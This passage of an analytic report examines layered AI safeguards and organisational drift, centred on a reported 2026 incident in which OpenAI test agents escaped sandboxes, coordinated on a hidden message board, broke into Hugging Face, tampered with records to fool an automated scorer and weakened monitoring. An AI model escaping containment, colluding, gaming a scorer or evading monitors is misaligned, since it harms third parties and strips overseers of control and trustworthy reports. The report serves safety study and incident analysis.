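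A safeguard can also change without its user noticing, so a company that tests its safeguards once may later be running different ones. For one judge, Yang requested a particular version of a model but got an earlier one in 50 of 112 batches. In 36 of those 50, the only sign was the version name recorded with each response.

### How much a good classifier adds

The clearest evidence that adding a safeguard can help comes from an experiment on small, older models. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) put seven safeguards around an open model and ran automated attacks for 100 harmful requests. With no added safeguards, the attacks succeeded 74 per cent of the time. A guard classifier, a separate model that checked both the request and the answer, cut that to 3 per cent. The same classifier was less effective against a second type of attack, letting through 19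 per cent.

Five of the other six safeguards made no measurable difference on their own against the main attack, and the sixth cut its success rate to 65 per cent. One of the six was a probe, a simple detector that looks for signs of harmful content in a model's internal activity. It blocked 89 per cent of harmful requests in their plain form but none of the requests that the main attack produced. A developer who tested it only on plain requests would have thought it was a strong layer.

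Combining the six safeguards cut the attack's success rate to 57 per cent, which was better than the best of them achieved alone. But Alotaibi and Ahmed had predicted 47 per cent by counting the requests for which all six had failed separately, a method that already allowed for overlap between their failures. The combination delivered less than half of the expected improvement over the best single safeguard. In a working stack, one safeguard may change the text that another receives, so separate tests don't reliably predict how the safeguards will perform together.

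Alotaibi and Ahmed found little sign that similarities in design explained why safeguards failed together. Two separate runs of the attack on the unprotected model agreed about as closely as any pair of safeguards did. Most of the overlap arose because some harmful requests were easier to get answered than others. This seems to conflict with Yang's finding that rules and judges overlapped less than two judges did. But four of the seven safeguards let nearly every attack through unchanged, which left few differences to measure.

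The stack also made the model less useful to honest users. Of 100 harmless requests, the unprotected model refused 8, the guard classifier alone refused 26, and all seven safeguards together refused 83. In total, 23 of the requests were not refused by any safeguard on its own. The harmless requests were deliberate counterparts to the harmful ones, so ordinary users would probably have met fewer refusals. The full stack did not stop a measurably larger share of attacks than the classifier alone, so for this model and this attack, the classifier was well worth adding but the other six safeguards were not.

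An AI model graded the answers in these tests. It refused to judge 240 of 8,003 cases, and most of those refusals came after successful attacks. Counting them as safe answers would have understated the attack's success rate by 7 to 9 percentage points for each safeguard.

The experiment used models from 2023, so its percentages are not estimates for current products. But newer systems can fail too. Alotaibi and Ahmed cite work from 2026 in which McKenzie and colleagues defeated a whole pipeline of safeguards.

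### Several training methods, one layer

A model's trained refusals may themselves come from several techniques, and a developer might count each as a layer. Dung and Mai asked whether such techniques would fail in the same circumstances. They compared seven techniques, some in use and some only proposed, with seven conditions that might defeat them:

- **Cost:** safety makes the model so expensive or weak that developers skip it.
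- **Leaps:** AI abilities become extreme or improve very suddenly.
- **Deception:** the model learns early in training to fake good behaviour.
- **Collusion:** AI systems work together against the people overseeing them.
- **Spillover:** training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes the model misbehave more widely.
- **Hard judging:** checking an answer is not much easier than producing it.
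- **Generalisation:** the lessons of training carry over to new situations in dangerous ways.

| Technique | How it works | Conditions that may defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Rewards answers that people prefer | Leaps, deception, spillover, hard judging, generalisation |
| AI feedback | Rewards answers that another model prefers, using written principles | The same five, and collusion |
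| Weak-to-strong training | Trains a strong model under a weaker supervisor | The same five, and collusion |
| Debate | Two AI systems argue before a human judge | Leaps, collusion, spillover, hard judging, generalisation; cost unclear |
| Representation engineering | Finds and alters internal patterns linked to traits such as honesty | Deception, generalisation |
| Scientist AI | Explains and predicts without pursuing goals | Cost; leaps and collusion unclear |
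| Iterated amplification | People divide hard tasks among weaker AI systems and train a stronger one on the results | Cost, generalisation |

The first three techniques are the easiest to adopt, and they share five of the seven conditions. A developer that uses all three therefore has less backup than three independent safeguards would provide. Debate and representation engineering look like a better combination, because only dangerous generalisation clearly threatens both. But Dung and Mai acknowledge that nobody knows whether debate works in practice.

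They filled in each table entry by argument, drawing on earlier research, and measured no failure rates. Some entries are debatable, since their text says that deception and collusion could arise under iterated amplification but their table counts neither. Counting shared conditions also ignores how likely each one is. Several techniques would fail in a sudden leap in ability, but that does no harm if such leaps never happen. The analysis therefore can't show where real techniques fall between complete independence and complete overlap, the extremes in their example of ten techniques.

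Dung and Mai also left out monitoring and other controls outside the model, which they consider promising additions because they work so differently from training. From Tarn's point of view, all seven techniques are ways of building or training the model, so none of them replaces a permission check.

### What developers have published

AI developers openly say that they rely on layered safeguards. Dung and Mai report that OpenAI lists defence in depth as a core principle of its safety work, and that Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan cites it as a way to prevent misuse. According to the science magazine Foom, Anthropic and Microsoft have published similar intentions. The strategy is reasonable given that the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, as quoted by Dung and Mai, concluded that no current method could reliably prevent even plainly unsafe outputs.

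Much less attention has gone to whether the layers fail separately. Dung told Foom that there had "not been much systematic thinking" about what defence in depth requires of AI companies. Foom's article states that the companies' techniques don't meet the standard, but Dung's paper reaches only tentative conclusions about training methods.

In 2025 Dung and Mai knew of no earlier study devoted to identifying which AI safety techniques share failures. In August 2026 Alotaibi and Ahmed wrote that security researchers routinely recommended stacking safeguards but had not measured whether any two of them failed on different inputs. Their experiment and Yang's are a start, but neither tested the complete set of safeguards around a developer's own product.

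A developer could collect much of the missing data during its ordinary tests by sending every request to every layer, even those an earlier layer has blocked, and counting how often the layers miss the same ones. It would still need to attack the whole system, because Alotaibi and Ahmed found that combining separate results made the stack look safer than it was.

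## Have AI companies come to accept small failures?

In December 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an essay applying Vaughan's idea to companies that sell AI agents, which are models that can take actions such as running programs or sending messages. He argued that vendors were selling agents despite knowing about prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text a model reads. Little harm had followed, and he thought vendors were treating that as a sign of safety. Seven months later, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems, after people at OpenAI had seen warnings.

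### "It worked last time"

Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, quotes Rehberger's main argument. A model doesn't follow its instructions reliably, especially when an attacker can add text to its input. Yet more and more products let a model's output trigger actions with real consequences. Most of those actions go well, so vendors relax, and some stop asking a person to approve them. In Rehberger's words, organisations "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

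Rehberger's reasoning about evidence is sound. A year without known incidents gave little evidence about Tarn's email scanners, and it gives even less about an agent that few capable attackers have tried to hijack. Rehberger is also right that the weakness is well known.

Rehberger's evidence about the vendors is weaker because it comes from outside the companies. Outsiders can see that a product acts without asking permission, but it is much harder to tell whether its makers once required permission, argued about it and gradually gave up the requirement. A company that never had the stricter rule can't have drifted away from it, and one that dropped the rule after careful tests may have reasonably accepted the risk. His case would be stronger with a record of how often successive versions of the same agent asked for approval, and of the reasons for each change.

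Simon Willison, the programmer who proposed the two-model defence against prompt injection, shared Rehberger's concern. He had long wondered whether anyone would care about the problem until an attack caused economic harm and made headlines.

Some vendors have looked for security flaws without waiting for an attack. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the company gave the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) early access to ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user. CAISI's testers found two new flaws. At first they thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because the product's other protections would block their use. Then they combined the flaws with an attack that hijacked the agent, and the resulting exploit chain worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and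 impersonate the user on other websites.

A company that invites government specialists to attack its product is doing more than relying on a lack of attacks. But even these specialists, whose job was to be suspicious, at first thought another layer made two flaws harmless and nearly dismissed them. Tarn's engineers made the same judgement about the document reader.

### Six weeks of warnings

The headlines Willison had in mind came in July 2026, although no outside attacker was involved. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The fullest account is OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August.

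OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. The agents worked in sandboxes with no direct internet connection and got the software they needed from an internal service. OpenAI had set up this service partly so that the sandboxes would not have to contact public websites.

The trouble started earlier, in training, when an agent received a task on 8 May that depended on files it could not reach. It tried to reach the internet through the internal service and failed. On 12 May another agent left a note in the service asking for a missing file, and the next day other agents began finding such notes and adding their own. By 26 May, with help from information in these notes, agents had got around the restrictions and reached the internet.

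Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed cases of forbidden internet access. OpenAI's account does not describe the team's response.

On 27 June a security monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity in the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym test and found that agents were using the service as a message board and a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. By then agents had held administrator rights over the service for several hours, though nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the responders knew this.

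The agents carried on for another week, until their activity overloaded the service late on 4 July. The next day, responders investigating the failure found that someone or something had gained administrator-level control. OpenAI took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. It then rebuilt the service, blocked the flaw the agents had used, and reported it to the software's maker. On 6 July, three attempts to reach the internet through the rebuilt service failed. OpenAI resumed its tests on 7 July.

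Within about a day, agents reached the internet again. They soon set up a new message board and found another previously unknown flaw. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, using credentials that its users had accidentally exposed online and flaws in the company's systems. They ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private collections of source code.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data was affected. On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring tool raised another alarm, this time about activity inside OpenAI's systems. Investigators followed it up, found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and on 20 July linked their own tests to the attack. OpenAI announced the link the next day.

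OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour from 7 to 13 July. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that they identified about 1,200 agents on the message board. These agents had sent 70,000 messages between them, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

The two accounts differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI says the agents were trying to find or steal solutions to their tasks. METR and Redwood found that the agents had already worked out how to produce an answer to any task, and spent most of their effort trying to make the answers look properly obtained to the automated scorer. On this account, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. If METR and Redwood are right, the agents' main target was one of the checks on their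 own conduct. OpenAI's report also describes attempts to deceive the scorer, so the disagreement is about emphasis.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* concludes that OpenAI missed some of the warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI concedes part of this, writing that with hindsight some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

### The repair of 5 July

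When OpenAI's engineers rebuilt the service, they removed the flaw they had found, but this could not undo what the agents had learned. The internal research model that drove most of the attack had been in training while the first message board and the route to the internet were open. After the rebuild, agents running on that model found a new way to leave messages in the same service.

OpenAI later searched its training records for similar behaviour. In one case, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It got access to the original, copied it and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. During one training run that contributed to the research model, agents probed systems outside their task more and more often. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as sharing prohibited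 data, rose sharply.

ExploitGym itself made the problem worse. Its creators had suggested that some of its tasks might be impossible, and OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents that OpenAI let work longer were also more likely to end up on the board.

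The responders on 5 July did not have this analysis, but those on 27 June had already seen agents passing messages between tests that were supposed to be separate. That was a problem whether or not the software had a flaw. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know in early July about the message board or how much the agents' communication mattered. OpenAI therefore repaired the service without removing the cause of the damage, much as NASA's technicians had replaced tiles broken by foam.

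### Which layers failed?

OpenAI protected its tests with several layers of security and chose not to use others. The table lists the main layers.

| Layer | State in July 2026 | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests | Switched off | OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability |
| Production instructions, and a second model that reviews risky actions | Absent | OpenAI gave research models simpler instructions and no reviewer |
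| The models' own training | Weak | Training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around restrictions |
| Sandbox | Bypassed | Agents took control of the virtual machine around it on 9 July |
| Limits on internet access | Bypassed | The internal service could reach the internet even though the agents could not |
| Separation between tests | Weak | Agents in different tests used the same service and, until 5 July, the same credentials |
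| Security monitoring | Partly effective | The tools raised alarms on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, but did not reveal the attack on Hugging Face as it happened |
| Monitoring of the models' written reasoning | Largely absent | OpenAI had concentrated on agents that its staff used for coding |
| Human response | Partly effective | Staff let a test continue in June, and restarted testing two days after finding the compromise in July |

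OpenAI had left out the first two of the nine layers for these tests, and the internal service weakened several of the others at once. It gave agents a way out of the network and let agents in separate tests share what they found, so hundreds of agents could use what one discovered. This was a common-cause failure, and it came from a service OpenAI had installed partly for protection. Sagan warned that a new layer can weaken the others, and this case fits his warning better than most of his own examples do.

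The agents also attacked OpenAI itself. On 19 July they used a recently published Linux flaw to take over a machine in the research environment. Axios reports that they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool. OpenAI says this activity played no part in the attack on Hugging Face, but it was still an exploit chain that used a publicly known flaw, and it exposed a tool meant to detect such chains.

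### Would the missing safeguards have worked?

OpenAI argues that the safeguards it uses for customers would have flagged the agents' conduct. If so, the incident is better evidence about its laboratory than about its products. The claim has three parts, all based on the company's own tests, some of which it calls preliminary.

OpenAI says its classifiers would have flagged the agents' work on ExploitGym as unsafe. That is believable, but ExploitGym consists of hacking tasks, so any classifier that blocks hacking should flag an agent that is doing what the test requires. Flagging that work wouldn't show that the classifiers can tell a permitted attack from a forbidden one. OpenAI also couldn't have left the classifiers on and still measured what it wanted to measure.

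OpenAI also found that the instructions and software it uses in its products could cut the models' tendency to attack systems outside the test more than a hundredfold. A hundredfold cut would have reduced the 700 agents that joined the attack to about seven. They would have shared far fewer discoveries, but a single agent found the 14 Hugging Face credentials and posted them for the others. Forlini notes that OpenAI did not publish the instructions it gave the agents in July, which makes the comparison hard for outsiders to check.

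The last part concerns the model that reviews risky actions, which OpenAI ran on records of the incident. It would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every record tested. But OpenAI already knew what had happened in those records, and it doesn't say how many harmless actions the reviewer would also have flagged. A flag also helps only if someone acts on it. The monitoring tool flagged the agents on 27 June and responders correctly identified the source, but the test continued.

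The safeguards would probably have helped, but OpenAI switched some of them off where it ran its most dangerous tests on a model it never meant to release. It relied on the sandbox and the network limits instead, the kind of substitute that Tarn's exception form called a "compensating control".

### How well does Vaughan's theory fit?

Some of this history looks a lot like NASA's. OpenAI's standard was that the agents in these tests should not reach the internet or one another. Its staff knew of breaches and investigated them, and nobody appears to have hidden anything. After the worst breach before the attack, they made a repair and restarted two days later, apparently satisfied that the repair had fixed the problem. Mulloy's launch constraint worked similarly, because at each review NASA considered the damaged seals and then let the next flight go ahead.

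The rest of Vaughan's account fits less well. She described a group that accepted one departure after another for years, judging each by the one before. At OpenAI, about six and a half weeks passed between the first sighting of the behaviour and the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's report records one clear decision to tolerate the behaviour in that time, the on-call advice of 27 June. The response on 5 July was stricter, whereas in Vaughan's account the standard loosens over time. OpenAI hasn't published the reasons for the June advice, so we can't tell whether the staff took the lack of harm so far as evidence of safety.

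They may have had a simpler reason. Agents in ExploitGym are supposed to hack things, so an alarm about hacking can look like proof that the test is running. If similar alarms had turned out to be harmless before, the advice might reflect a standard that had already slipped, but if this was the first such alarm, it was more likely a plain misjudgement. The log of earlier alarms from the same tests would help show which it was.

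Structural secrecy, Vaughan's term for the way an organisation's structure hides problems from those in charge, fits better than the rest of her theory. One team saw the message board in May, the on-call staff identified it in June, and in July the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about it. NASA's leaders at least received bad news in a shortened form, whereas OpenAI's seem not to have received the most important part. Because of this secrecy, no single group saw the whole series of departures, although Vaughan's process depends on a group doing so.

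Two allegations in a lawsuit that California filed against OpenAI on 16 November 2026 could lengthen the history. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the state alleges the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it discouraged employees from speaking up about safety. Whether the 80 cases support Vaughan's theory depends on when OpenAI learned of them. If its staff knew about dozens of them before July and kept testing, the case for normalisation would be much stronger. If they found most of them afterwards, by searching old records, the number shows how much they had missed. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports that OpenAI has not answered the state's detailed questions about these incidents, and that no court has tested any of the allegations.

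The other claim comes from a Reuters investigation, which Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* (2026) relays. Five people familiar with the matter said that concerns about weak security had reached OpenAI's executives and board over several years. They said staff had too much access to internal documents, and researchers often changed internal testing tools without a rigorous security check of each change. OpenAI replied that it keeps its most sensitive projects in separate, restricted systems and regularly checks its internal tools. The sources are anonymous, and many of their concerns were about spies and leaks rather than agents. But years of warnings about loosely checked tools would resemble the O-ring history more than six weeks of alarms do.

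### Neglect or bad training?

Many people who work in computer security think OpenAI ran dangerous software without basic precautions, and they see no need for a theory from sociology to explain it. AI as Normal Technology, a publication about the effects of AI on society, describes this as also the dominant reaction among technologists outside the AI industry. The shared credentials, the unfixed Linux flaw and the lack of close monitoring of the agents support this view.

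California's lawsuit turns this reading into a legal claim. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped. Ignoring a sign is a very different failing from missing one, and OpenAI's own report describes examples of both. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI's technical report says instead that the company's own alarm on 19 July started the investigation, and that the exchange with Hugging Face then confirmed the link.

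Neglect doesn't explain every flaw the agents found, or why they were trying to escape. Nobody had known about several of the flaws, including the one the agents used after the July repair, so no patching rule would have closed them.

Many AI safety researchers start from that second point and see the incident as a failure of alignment, the effort to make a model's behaviour match what its developers intend. The training records are good evidence for this view, and CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company considered the incident as much a failure of alignment as of security. According to AI as Normal Technology, many of these researchers also expect such incidents to become more frequent and more damaging as agents learn to hide their reasoning.

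The July agents tampered with records of their actions to fool the automated scorer, but OpenAI found that they wrote openly about it in their reasoning, and that the tampering it observed never reached the logs its monitors use. It also found little sign that the agents were trying to deceive human reviewers. Someone reading their reasoning in June would probably have understood what was going on. This is somewhat reassuring about the models of July 2026, but OpenAI is harder to excuse for not looking, and later models may not write about tampering so openly.

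### Was it a normal accident?

Silicon Prairies' *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) borrows Perrow's phrase and compares the attack to the Morris worm. In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a student at Cornell, released a program meant to measure the size of the early internet. A coding mistake made it spread out of control, and within hours it reached about 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of the network. A Cornell commission found that Morris had shown "reckless disregard" for the consequences, but also that he had worked in a computing culture without clear rules on security.

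The worm led to the first national computer emergency response team, which began with four part-time staff. Comparable teams elsewhere took about another fifteen years to build. Silicon Prairies argues that we should expect accidents like OpenAI's as technology becomes more complicated, and even welcome them, because institutions learn from them. Robert Joyce, the former official who sat on the board that reviewed the Microsoft intrusion, also compared the Hugging Face attack to the worm, calling it the most consequential hack since then.

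The attack was not a "normal" accident in Perrow's sense, because it met only half of his definition. The interactions were complex, since agents in tests that were supposed to be separate had begun to meet through a service for supplying software. But the system was not tightly coupled, and people had time to prevent the accident. Two weeks passed between the June alarm and the break-in at Hugging Face, and OpenAI's staff could have stopped the tests on any of those days. They did stop them briefly on 5 July.

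The hopeful part of the argument also depends on people treating an accident as a warning. OpenAI had several small accidents in May and June but learned too little from them to prevent the larger one in July.

### A middle position

AI as Normal Technology tries to reconcile the security and alignment readings. Like the security specialists, it holds that known methods would have prevented the attack and that companies should be liable for what their agents do. But it agrees with the alignment researchers that the problem isn't solved, because those methods may not contain more capable agents. Its main proposal is to invest in control, meaning protections outside the model that work even when the model misbehaves, and in company rules to make sure staff use them. It argues that extra money would do more good there than in alignment.

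This reading is the most useful for explaining why the layers failed together, because it treats the decision to leave a known protection unused as a problem in itself. It is less convincing about timing. The publication has long held that dangerous AI behaviour will appear gradually, while still mild enough to correct, and it counts these incidents as support because the agents were clumsy and did little serious harm. The public did learn about rogue agents before they caused a disaster. But inside OpenAI, a milder form of the same behaviour had been visible for weeks and still wasn't corrected in time.

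The publication admits it was too confident that AI companies would take basic precautions, and that it paid too little attention to what could go wrong while they were developing and testing models. The July incident began in training and reached its worst point during a test.

### The companies' side

OpenAI has disclosed far more about this incident than companies usually do about their own mistakes. It acknowledged responsibility the day after it made the connection. METR received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, including their raw reasoning, and called this an excellent precedent for independent investigations. Forlini (2026) reports in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* that OpenAI published six further cases in September under a new disclosure framework.

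On 25 July OpenAI also stopped all training and use of the research model behind the attack, and in August it paused some other work and delayed its next model, Astra. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems*, OpenAI later cancelled the launch of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal tests reportedly found more deception than in earlier models. NASA, by contrast, never grounded the shuttle over its O-rings before *Challenger* was lost. An organisation that had fully normalised such failures would be unlikely to cancel a major launch because of one.

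But these steps came after a public embarrassment, when most organisations are careful. State attorneys general were already demanding documents, and the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) notes that OpenAI had called the attack a "warning shot". Its conduct since July is therefore better evidence of how it responds to a scandal than of how it treats a small failure that nobody outside the company has noticed.

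According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*, OpenAI disclosed in October that two of its agents had weakened internal monitoring during routine coding work, and said it had no satisfying explanation yet.

In response to California's lawsuit, OpenAI said the state was singling it out for a problem that every major AI developer had found. There is some truth in this, since KPBS reports that Anthropic and Meta have also found that their systems broke into places they shouldn't have. But sharing the problem may make each company more comfortable with it, because people often judge what is acceptable by what their competitors do. Much less is public about the decisions Anthropic and Meta made before their own incidents, so the evidence for or against normalisation in the industry is mostly about OpenAI.

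More evidence may soon come from outsiders. In the week of the lawsuit, OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they will get access to internal models, training data and monitoring systems. Apollo is also due to see flagged behaviour and records of when OpenAI intervened. If those records go back far enough, they could show whether OpenAI had regularly made decisions like the one of 27 June.

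## What stops small failures from being accepted?

OpenAI's on-call staff let a test continue on 27 June 2026 even though they knew its agents were misusing an internal service. They needed a reason to treat the failure as serious while the other layers still seemed to be working, more than they needed a better alarm. The remedies below are meant to provide that reason. Each acts on a different step of Vaughan's process, in which a group notices a failure, judges it harmless, carries on, and then treats the result as normal.

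### Recording failures that another layer caught

Tarn Freight's engineers could have recorded the November intrusion as a blocked attack, which would make the system look strong, or as a failure of the login check, which someone would then have to explain. Counting such events as incidents intervenes early in Vaughan's sequence, before the group has agreed on what the failure means.

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published ten voluntary practices that apply this idea to AI agents in training and testing. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, a control incident occurs when agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's controls. A near miss stops short of this but carries a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. By these definitions, the forbidden internet access that an OpenAI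 team noticed in May would probably have been a control incident rather than a near miss.

The main problem with investigating every failure is the number of them. Even when the provider's email scanner works properly, about ten malicious attachments a year get past it to Tarn's server, and investigating each one would waste time. Tarn would do better to count them all and investigate only when the number rises or the method is new.

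A report must also reach someone who can act on it. In May 2026 CISA learned from a journalist that keys to its cloud systems were in a public code repository. The researcher who found them had sent nine emails and received no answer, according to Help Net Security's *CISA folds its own hard-won lessons into coordinated vulnerability disclosure guidance* (2026). CISA later published a review admitting that its reporting channels were poorly defined.

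### What near-miss reporting has achieved elsewhere

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard, after its crew misunderstood when they could descend. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but no system passed the warning to other airlines.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976 as a response to this gap. NASA runs it for the Federal Aviation Administration, so pilots don't have to report their mistakes to the agency that can punish them. NASA removes names from the reports, and a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. It now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year. Flying has become much safer since 1976, but aircraft, navigation and training have also improved, so it's unclear from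 the trend how much reporting contributed.

Peter Madsen, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley made a more direct test in a 2016 study of US airlines from 1990 to 2007. Their statistical model compared each airline with its own record at other times. Airlines improved after accidents, whether their own or other companies', and after near misses in which the danger was obvious. They didn't improve after near misses that gave no clear warning of serious danger. The study was observational, and accidents are rare enough to make such estimates uncertain. But a failure that another layer quietly stops usually gives no clear warning either, so the result is a reason to doubt that reports alone will be enough.

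Dillon and Tinsley had already found a possible reason in experiments published in 2008. People judged a manager whose space mission had escaped disaster by luck much as they judged one whose mission had succeeded without needing luck. In another task, people who knew of earlier near misses were more willing to take a risk. A near-miss report should therefore describe what would have happened without the luck. Tarn's report could have begun by saying that a stranger needed only one more permission to reach every customer's bank details.

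Voluntary reports can miss most of the harm that occurs in hospitals. David Classen and colleagues (2011) checked 795 patient records from three American hospitals. A systematic review of the records found 354 cases of harm from medical care, while the hospitals' voluntary reporting systems had picked up four. A department with few reports may be safe, or its staff may have stopped reporting.

The methods for getting people to report should work in security too, because engineers have much the same reasons as pilots to keep quiet. A fall in near misses is harder to interpret, however. It is fairly good news at an airline, but at Tarn it could mean only that attackers were busy elsewhere. Airlines can share a warning about a mountain freely, whereas publishing a detailed report of an unrepaired flaw helps attackers. Organisations can share such reports privately until a fix is ready, though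 this delays the warning for everyone outside the group.

Legal risk may be the bigger obstacle for AI companies. National Law Review expects the new definitions to affect contracts, insurance questionnaires and the evidence that opponents demand in lawsuits. A company that records every near miss therefore creates evidence that people suing it could demand. Unless the company gets protection like the pilots', a strict reporting rule could lead its staff to write less down.

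### Testing a layer with the others out of the way

Tarn relied on its sandbox in two separate decisions without testing it. It could have hired a tester, given them control of a program inside the sandbox, and asked them to escape. This kind of test, called assumed breach, checks whether the next layer will contain an attacker, as people claim when they excuse a failure in the first layer.

CISA's testers attacked two organisations that run critical infrastructure, at their request, and CISA published the results in August 2026. Bennet (2026), in *CISA Rolls Out Red Team Advisory to Sharpen Cyber Defense Practices*, reports that at the first organisation the testers took over several workstations, gained wide privileges and moved to other systems without the security team noticing. The second organisation caught and isolated the first intrusion. The testers then switched to an assumed breach,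 and the defenders caught only part of what followed. This second stage was worth paying for because nobody would have learned how the inner layers performed if the test had ended when the first layer worked. Two volunteers are too few to show what is typical.

Testing a live system by switching off a layer leaves it exposed, so it's safer to use a copy or give the tester access behind the layer. Under the October practices, operators should have people and AI systems attack their controls before relying on them. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* quotes the condition that AI systems should do this only where their stray actions could not harm critical systems. OpenAI's July tests, which ran without its classifiers, show why that condition is needed.

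A test result also goes out of date. Tarn's sandbox might have passed in March but would have failed in September, after another team opened it to the company network.

### Stop rules written before work begins

With a stop rule, a group decides in advance which failures will halt its work, before anyone has a launch or test run to lose. US nuclear plants have such rules in their licences. If one of two emergency cooling systems fails, for example, operators commonly have 72 hours to repair it before they must begin shutting down. This lets the plant run on its remaining layers of protection, but only for a limited time.

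After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI adopted a much shorter limit. Its most serious alerts now page staff at any hour, and staff who can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false are expected to pause the activity. At Thiokol in 1986, and apparently at OpenAI on 27 June, the default when in doubt was to carry on, but under the new rule it is to stop.

False alarms make it harder to stop small failures from being accepted. Suppose a company runs 10,000 agents a week and two of them need stopping. If its monitor catches both but wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of the rest, staff will receive about 50 false alarms, and only one alarm in 26 will be real. After a few months, a tired responder may get used to dismissing most alarms within half an hour. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1 per cent would make one alarm in six real, which would probably do more good than adding another monitor.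 The company could also have a second person recheck a sample of dismissed alarms, and plant realistic test alarms to see whether staff still respond.

Strict rules can also tempt people to avoid triggering them. Someone who knows that a "severe" rating will stop a week's work has a reason to choose "moderate". It helps if the person who sets the rating has no stake in the work and if staff don't suffer for stopping a run that turns out to be harmless.

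### Exceptions that run out

Expiry dates can stop the last step of the process, when a temporary departure becomes the standard, but they work poorly if renewal is easy. Tarn's exception expired after six months, and the new head of IT renewed it for a year after reading one form. At NASA, Mulloy waived his own launch constraint for six flights in a row.

These cases suggest that renewal should be harder than the first approval. Tarn could require a new test of the sandbox each time, refuse to count "no incidents so far" as a reason, and send a second renewal to someone more senior. If nobody approves the renewal, the portal should stop accepting documents until the engineers repair the reader. But customers would then have to send their forms another way, and engineers working against a deadline might install a bad fix.

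The evidence for expiry dates is weaker than the evidence for near-miss reporting, since these cases mainly show how the dates fail. A company could use its own records to test them by comparing how long exceptions last, and how many end in a repair, before and after it tightens the rules. The October practices should make such comparisons easier for AI developers, because operators are to record why they restarted after an incident and what risk they accepted.

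### Reviewers the project cannot overrule

A reviewer outside the production line can resist pressure to keep the work going and can see problems that the organisation's structure hides from its leaders. To be useful, the reviewer needs both access to the facts and the power to stop the work.

CISA has the access to stop small failures from being accepted, but lacks much of the power. Its parent department's inspector general found that 88 of 102 civilian agencies had missed the June 2025 deadline set by an earlier directive on cloud security. Forty had not submitted a complete list of their cloud systems on time. Executive Gov's *DHS OIG Says CISA Cannot Enforce SCuBA Requirements* reports that CISA had held more than 80 training and outreach sessions and alerted the late agencies, but had no legal power to compel them to comply. Legal power might not have solved the problem, because an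 understaffed agency can miss a binding deadline too.

Outside reviewers don't always use their power to stop unsafe operation, and they can come to accept the same risks as the people they review. In 2001 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was ready to order the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio to shut down by the end of the year to check for cracks. The owner asked for more time, and the NRC agreed to wait until February. In March 2002 workers found that leaking acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that concern about the owner's costs had influenced the delay.

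Under the October practices, senior leaders should approve the risk before a training run or test starts or resumes, and independent auditors should examine the controls. The leaders can stop the work but usually want the product. The auditors have less reason to want it, but they can only advise. A stronger arrangement would let the auditors block a restart until someone had answered their objections in writing. This would delay developers, sometimes because an auditor had misunderstood the work.

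### Four routes to Tarn's database

All of these remedies take time, so an organisation has to choose where to use them first. Attack-path analysis helps by mapping the routes an intruder could take to something valuable and looking for weaknesses that several routes share.

Suppose Tarn finds six weaknesses that form four routes to its customer database. The percentages are the engineers' estimates of how likely an attacker is to get past each weakness in the coming year.

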